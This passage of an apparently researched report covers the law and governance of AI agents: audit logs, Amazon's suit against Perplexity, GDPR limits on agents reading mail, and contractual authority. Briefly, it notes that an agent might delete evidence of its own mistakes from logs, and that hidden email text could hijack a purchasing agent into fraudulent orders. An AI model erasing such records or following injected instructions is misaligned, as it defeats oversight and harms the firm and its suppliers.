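Recording the name of an agent's sponsor isn't enough if that person left a year ago. The firm could transfer responsibility for the agent as part of its normal process for departing employees, and disable any agent that nobody agrees to take on. A deputy is useful too, since an agent can go wrong while its sponsor is on holiday.

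Outsiders can use labels to find out whom to contact. X, for example, marks bot accounts "Automated by" followed by the owner's account name. If the owner's account belongs to a company, the label doesn't show which employee is responsible.

Logs have to be more precise than labels. When Mac's agent posted his bank balances under his name, a log naming both Mac and the agent would have made the cause clear.

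Workday's log records only the agent for background tasks, so the firm needs a separate record of who activated the agent and approved its access. Otherwise an investigator could see that the room-planning agent read the chief executive's calendar at 3 a.m. but not who had allowed it.

South suggests linking log entries to specific authorisations. If each entry included the ID of the grant that allowed the action, an administrator who withdrew an approval given in March could search for everything the agents had done under it. That would help the firm find copied data and further credentials, which remain after the grant is withdrawn.

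Booth and colleagues raise many of the same issues in their 2026 concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but as questions for public comment instead of requirements. They ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to handle authority an agent exercises on someone else's behalf. They also ask how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation and keep tamper-proof logs of those actions. An agent with administrative powers might be able to delete the evidence of its own mistakes from ordinary logs.

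## Whose permission may still be missing after a valid consent?

An authorisation server records Alice's consent without checking whether she was entitled to give it. A website the agent uses may forbid AI agents. Her inbox contains messages from people who don't know about the agent and haven't agreed to let it read them. Her employer may not have authorised her to make purchases on the company's behalf. The stored grant can serve as evidence in a dispute, but whether her consent was enough depends on the law, which varies by country.

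### Does a website have to agree as well?

In the United States, Amazon has been fighting the AI company Perplexity over almost exactly this question. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Nobody doubts that the customer agreed, since the customer signs in and gives the instructions, but Amazon did not give its permission.

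Perplexity's Assistant works in a browser where the customer has already signed in, so it doesn't need a token that Amazon could refuse to issue. Amazon has to recognise the agent before it can stop it. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon also tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, then sued in a federal court in California in November 2025. In its complaint, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising an automated browser as a human user.

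Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Perplexity argued that its customers accessed Amazon themselves, using a tool of their choice. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers directed every step. In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon compared Perplexity to someone who sends a mail bomb and then blames the postman. Perplexity objected that the comparison treated its users as deliverymen following its orders, and said the users gave the orders.

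| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Temporarily bars the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts |
| By 17 March | Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit | Puts the ban on hold during the appeal |
| 4 August | Ninth Circuit | Cancels the ban and returns the case to the district court |
| 10 September | Ninth Circuit | Rejects Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban |

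The district judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the question was close but that Amazon would probably win. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she reasoned that if a website prohibits AI agents, their continued access may be illegal even with the user's permission.

The three appeal judges disagreed. Their opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depends on how the Assistant works, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out in detail:

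1. The browser on the customer's own computer requests a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the customer's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. They also held that the Assistant itself couldn't break the law, because the CFAA applies to people and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, so they resolved any doubt in Perplexity's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent.

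### What the appeal court left undecided

The judges did not rule on whether the user's permission is enough. They found that Perplexity wasn't accessing Amazon's computers, so they didn't need to decide whether it had authorisation to do so.

They also limited the ruling to the two anti-hacking laws and the evidence so far, and decided only who is likely to win, not the case itself. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomes the result but thinks Perplexity may still face legal trouble. In comments on the same page, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might have a claim against them. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, so a customer who sends an agent to the store may be breaking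 a contract even if nobody is committing a computer crime.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon is now relying on contract law and says that what Perplexity told the judges did not match how its own servers behaved. If Amazon could prove that those servers contact its store directly, it would disprove the fact on which the August ruling depends. By late September 2026, the case was back in the district court and the Assistant could still shop on Amazon.

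Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them, and had declined to remove Amazon from the product.

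### How far does the Facebook case still apply?

The leading earlier case is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. Facebook users clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!" to let it use their accounts, and it then sent messages through Facebook to their friends.

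Mintz's *Facebook v. Vachani* (2016) explains that the court accepted that this click gave Power authorisation at first. Facebook then sent a letter demanding that Power stop, and blocked its internet address. Power continued, and the court held that its access from then on was illegal, whatever the users wanted.

The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend can give permission to open the box, but the bank can still keep the visitor out. On this view, once a service has clearly objected, an agent needs the service's permission as well as the account holder's.

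The 2016 decision is still the law in the nine western states covered by the Ninth Circuit. The 2026 judges distinguished it because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) therefore warns developers that an agent that doesn't go through the user's computer carries more legal risk.

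Many agents don't run on the user's own computer. Grok Bots, for example, browse from a computer in the cloud. If a website told xAI to keep them out, the website could argue that xAI was in the same position as Power. But xAI could reply that each user has their own cloud computer and operates it themselves. In an older copyright case that Goldman mentions, a company's machines recorded television programmes for its customers, and the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. It isn't clear which comparison a court would prefer, and it seems odd that the legality of the same purchase could depend on where the browser runs.

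The 2016 decision also helps agents by limiting liability under the CFAA. Breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself. A website that wants to use that law has to withdraw permission explicitly, not just through a line in its terms.

### Should the user's permission be enough?

The best argument for the user is that Amazon doesn't get to choose a customer's browser or forbid a customer to ask a friend for help with an order. If every website could make its preferences legally binding, people would have to check each site's terms before using an agent there, and many would break the law by accident. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban on Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The EFF, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity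 in court, arguing that users operate the tool.

Amazon's best argument is that a hijacked or badly designed agent can place false orders, leaving the shop to deal with the refunds and angry customers. In its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are in the best position to guard against such harm and should set the terms on which agents enter. It also pointed out that food delivery apps respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

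Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. A rule that agents must identify themselves would address much of the security concern, but it would also make it easy for a shop to exclude a competitor's agent. The demand for identification and the demand for an unlimited veto need separate justifications, and the case for identification is much stronger.

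### The people in Alice's mailbox

Suppose Alice's work mailbox holds 20,000 messages from 1,500 people. The messages include a job applicant's CV, a colleague's explanation of her sick leave and a customer's complaint. If Alice or an administrator approves an agent to sort the mail, the agent can read all of it, even though none of the 1,500 senders has agreed to this.

In the European Union, the main law on this is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and puts most duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For Alice's work mail, that is usually her employer. The agent's supplier is normally a *processor*, which may use the data only on the employer's instructions. If the supplier decides to use the mail for its own purposes, such as developing a new product,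 it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal ground.

The GDPR uses the word "consent" for something quite different from a click on an OAuth prompt:

| | Consent prompt | Consent under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | Someone who can grant access to the resource | The person the data is about |
| What they agree to | Access, such as "read your mail" | A specific use, such as sorting mail by urgency |
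| Freedom to refuse | The software doesn't check | The person must have a real choice |
| Withdrawal | May leave tokens working until they expire | Must be as easy as giving consent |

A firm can have a technical grant without people's consent, or the reverse. Alice's click may be technically valid, but it can't count as the job applicant's consent to anything. Even if all 1,500 people signed a form agreeing to the agent, the agent still couldn't open the mailbox without a grant.

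The GDPR doesn't cover what people do purely for personal or household purposes. If Alice lets an agent sort her private mail, she doesn't need a legal ground under the GDPR for having it read her sister's letters. The company that supplies the agent doesn't get this exemption.

### Why employers can't rely on a click

An EU employer might ask its staff to consent to solve part of the problem, but the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. Its preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. An employee whose manager asks her to accept a new agent may worry about what will happen if she refuses.

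The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employers can't and shouldn't rely on employees' consent for most data processing at work. The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no bad consequences. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and staff who would rather not appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day.

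An AI agent could meet that standard if using it were optional. For example, Alice might be free to let an agent draft her replies or to write them herself, without her choice affecting her appraisal. Job C seems less likely to meet it, because the firm wants all 400 calendars and plans to read them whatever the staff say.

An organisation can break the law by asking for consent it isn't relying on. In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC's Greek business €150,000, partly because it had asked employees for consent while relying on other legal grounds. The request gave employees the false impression that they could say no.

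### Legal grounds other than consent

Consent is one of six grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR. A firm can also process data when this is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned, comply with a legal obligation, protect someone's life or carry out a public task. A firm that uses an agent for payroll could often rely on the employment contract and tax law.

For agents that sort mail or plan rooms, a private firm would most likely turn to the remaining ground, *legitimate interests*. The EU's Court of Justice applies three conditions:

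1. The firm, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in the processing.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't override it.

Job C easily meets the first condition, since a firm may reasonably want to know how many meeting rooms it needs. The second is harder to meet. To plan rooms, the agent needs each meeting's time and number of attendees, but not its title, which might be "Redundancy list, draft 2". If the firm could give the agent this data without the titles, it would struggle to justify letting the agent read them, even though an administrator had validly approved a permission that covers them.

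The third condition depends partly on what people would expect. Someone who writes to Alice probably expects her employer's software to filter out junk, but may not expect an agent to build a profile of everyone who has ever complained.

This also affects the 20 employees who refused or never answered when the agent asked for their calendars. If the firm relies on legitimate interests, it doesn't need their consent, so an unanswered prompt has no legal effect. But each of them has a right to object for reasons connected with their own situation. If someone objects, the firm must leave that person's data out unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. An employee who is hiding from a violent former partner and doesn't want her movements recorded in another system would have a strong case. The firm also has to tell people about the processing so that they can object.

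The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership, unless a further exception applies, and legitimate interests aren't among the exceptions. A calendar with "chemotherapy" or "union committee" in it contains such data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together in bulk and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

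On a strict reading, almost any agent that reads a mailbox would need one of these exceptions, because almost any mailbox contains a mention of somebody's illness. Firms can reply that this reading would make ordinary email software illegal too, and that a rule aimed at companies that profile people shouldn't apply to a program that only moves messages between folders. This reply is somewhat convincing for job B, but less so for an agent that can search 20,000 messages and answer questions about the people who wrote them.

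A separate body of law protects correspondence. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, which has jurisdiction over 46 countries, considered an employer that had monitored an engineer's work messaging account. The employer's 45-page transcript included his messages to his brother and his fiancée. Although the employer had the technical means to read the messages, the court held that Romania had failed to protect the engineer's private life and correspondence. The Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether he knew in advance how closely his employer would watch him.

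### Authority inside the firm

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the *principal*, and can make contracts on the principal's behalf. To avoid confusion with AI agents, we call such a person a representative here.

English and American law both recognise two main kinds of authority. *Actual authority* is what the principal has given the representative, either explicitly or by putting them in a job that normally includes it. *Apparent authority* is the authority that the principal's own conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe the representative has. Because of apparent authority, a firm can owe money under a contract that it had privately forbidden its representative to make.

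Technical rights are neither of these. Suppose the firm's rules let Omar, an application administrator, spend up to £500. His role in Microsoft's system also lets him grant an AI agent the app-only permission to approve invoices. The agent then approves one for £90,000. Omar's consent was technically valid, but he had no actual authority to spend that amount and so couldn't pass it on. Because the access is app-only, no employee's spending limit applies to the agent unless the firm builds one in.

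The firm could have Omar decide whether the agent may connect to the finance system, and have the finance director decide how much it may approve.

### When does a contract bind the firm?

English courts have worked out the rules on apparent authority in cases about people. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let one of its directors run the business as if he were managing director, though it had never appointed him to that post. He hired architects, and the company had to pay them because the board's conduct had made him appear to have the authority to do so.

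An outsider can't rely only on a representative's own word that they have authority. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), a company's manager falsely told a shipowner that the company had approved a three-year deal. The House of Lords held that the deal didn't bind the company, which had done nothing to suggest he could approve it himself.

Suppose Alice's firm uses an AI agent to order office furniture, with an internal limit of £2,000 per order. A regular supplier has already filled 30 of its orders. If an English court treated the agent as it would a human buyer, the likely results would be:

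| Order | Does the contract bind the firm? |
|---|---|
| £1,500 of chairs | Yes, because the agent had actual authority |
| £6,000 of chairs, when the supplier doesn't know about the limit | Probably, because the firm let the agent act as its buyer |
| £6,000 of chairs, when the firm has told the supplier about the limit | Probably not |
| £400,000 of chairs for a firm of 400 people | Doubtful, because a sensible supplier would check first |

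If the agent wrote "I am authorised to approve this" in its £400,000 order, that wouldn't help the supplier much, because the appearance of authority has to come from the firm. But even if the order was unauthorised, if the firm later learns about it and decides to keep the chairs, it has probably approved the contract and will have to pay.

### Is an AI agent a representative or a tool?

The table assumes that the rules for people carry over to software, and lawyers disagree about this. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, lets automated systems form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. On this view, the £6,000 order is the firm's own, made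 with a machine, so nobody needs to ask whether the machine had authority.

The argument for treating agents as tools is that it keeps responsibility with those who choose to use them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. It based the decision on careless misinformation rather than contract, and its rulings don't bind other courts, but few people would want the opposite result.

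The argument against treating agents as tools is that tools don't make choices their owners never considered. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), proposed applying the law of agency to software. A firm would be responsible for what its agent does within the agent's actual or apparent authority, but an outsider who could see that the agent had gone far beyond its role couldn't hold the firm to the deal. This seems fairer in the case of the £400,000 order. But a court that treats the agent as a tool could often reach the same result by asking whether the supplier must have realised the order was a mistake.

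That question is difficult when nobody on either side was watching. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that software on both sides made at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software knew when he wrote it, found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and upheld the trades. One judge dissented because he thought it was enough that any reasonable trader would have spotted the error at once. The majority's approach suited software that always does what its programmer specified, but it fits a language model poorly because the developer may not know what the agent will offer. Shumaker, a US law firm, sees a similar problem with laws that depend on what someone "knows" or "intends", since a court must first decide whose knowledge counts.

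The hardest case may be a hijacked agent. If hidden text in an email makes the furniture agent order £6,000 of chairs for delivery to a stranger, the firm can say that the order was the attacker's act, much like a forged signature. The supplier can say that the firm chose to let a program with a known weakness place orders, and that only the firm could have prevented the fraud. The supplier's argument seems stronger if the order looked like the previous 30, and weaker if the new delivery address should have made the supplier suspicious.

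### Can an agent dismiss someone?

A personnel agent might have permission to change an employee's status to "terminated", which stops her pay and closes her accounts. Under English law, changing the record isn't necessarily a dismissal, because employment tribunals ask how a reasonable person in the employee's position would have understood what the employer said. She might take an unexplained gap in her pay for an error, but a formal letter from the personnel department would look like a real dismissal, and the firm might find it hard to argue later that only a director had the authority to send it.

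In the EU, the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, as a dismissal does. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An administrator who approves the agent's access to the personnel system can't give that consent on the employee's behalf.
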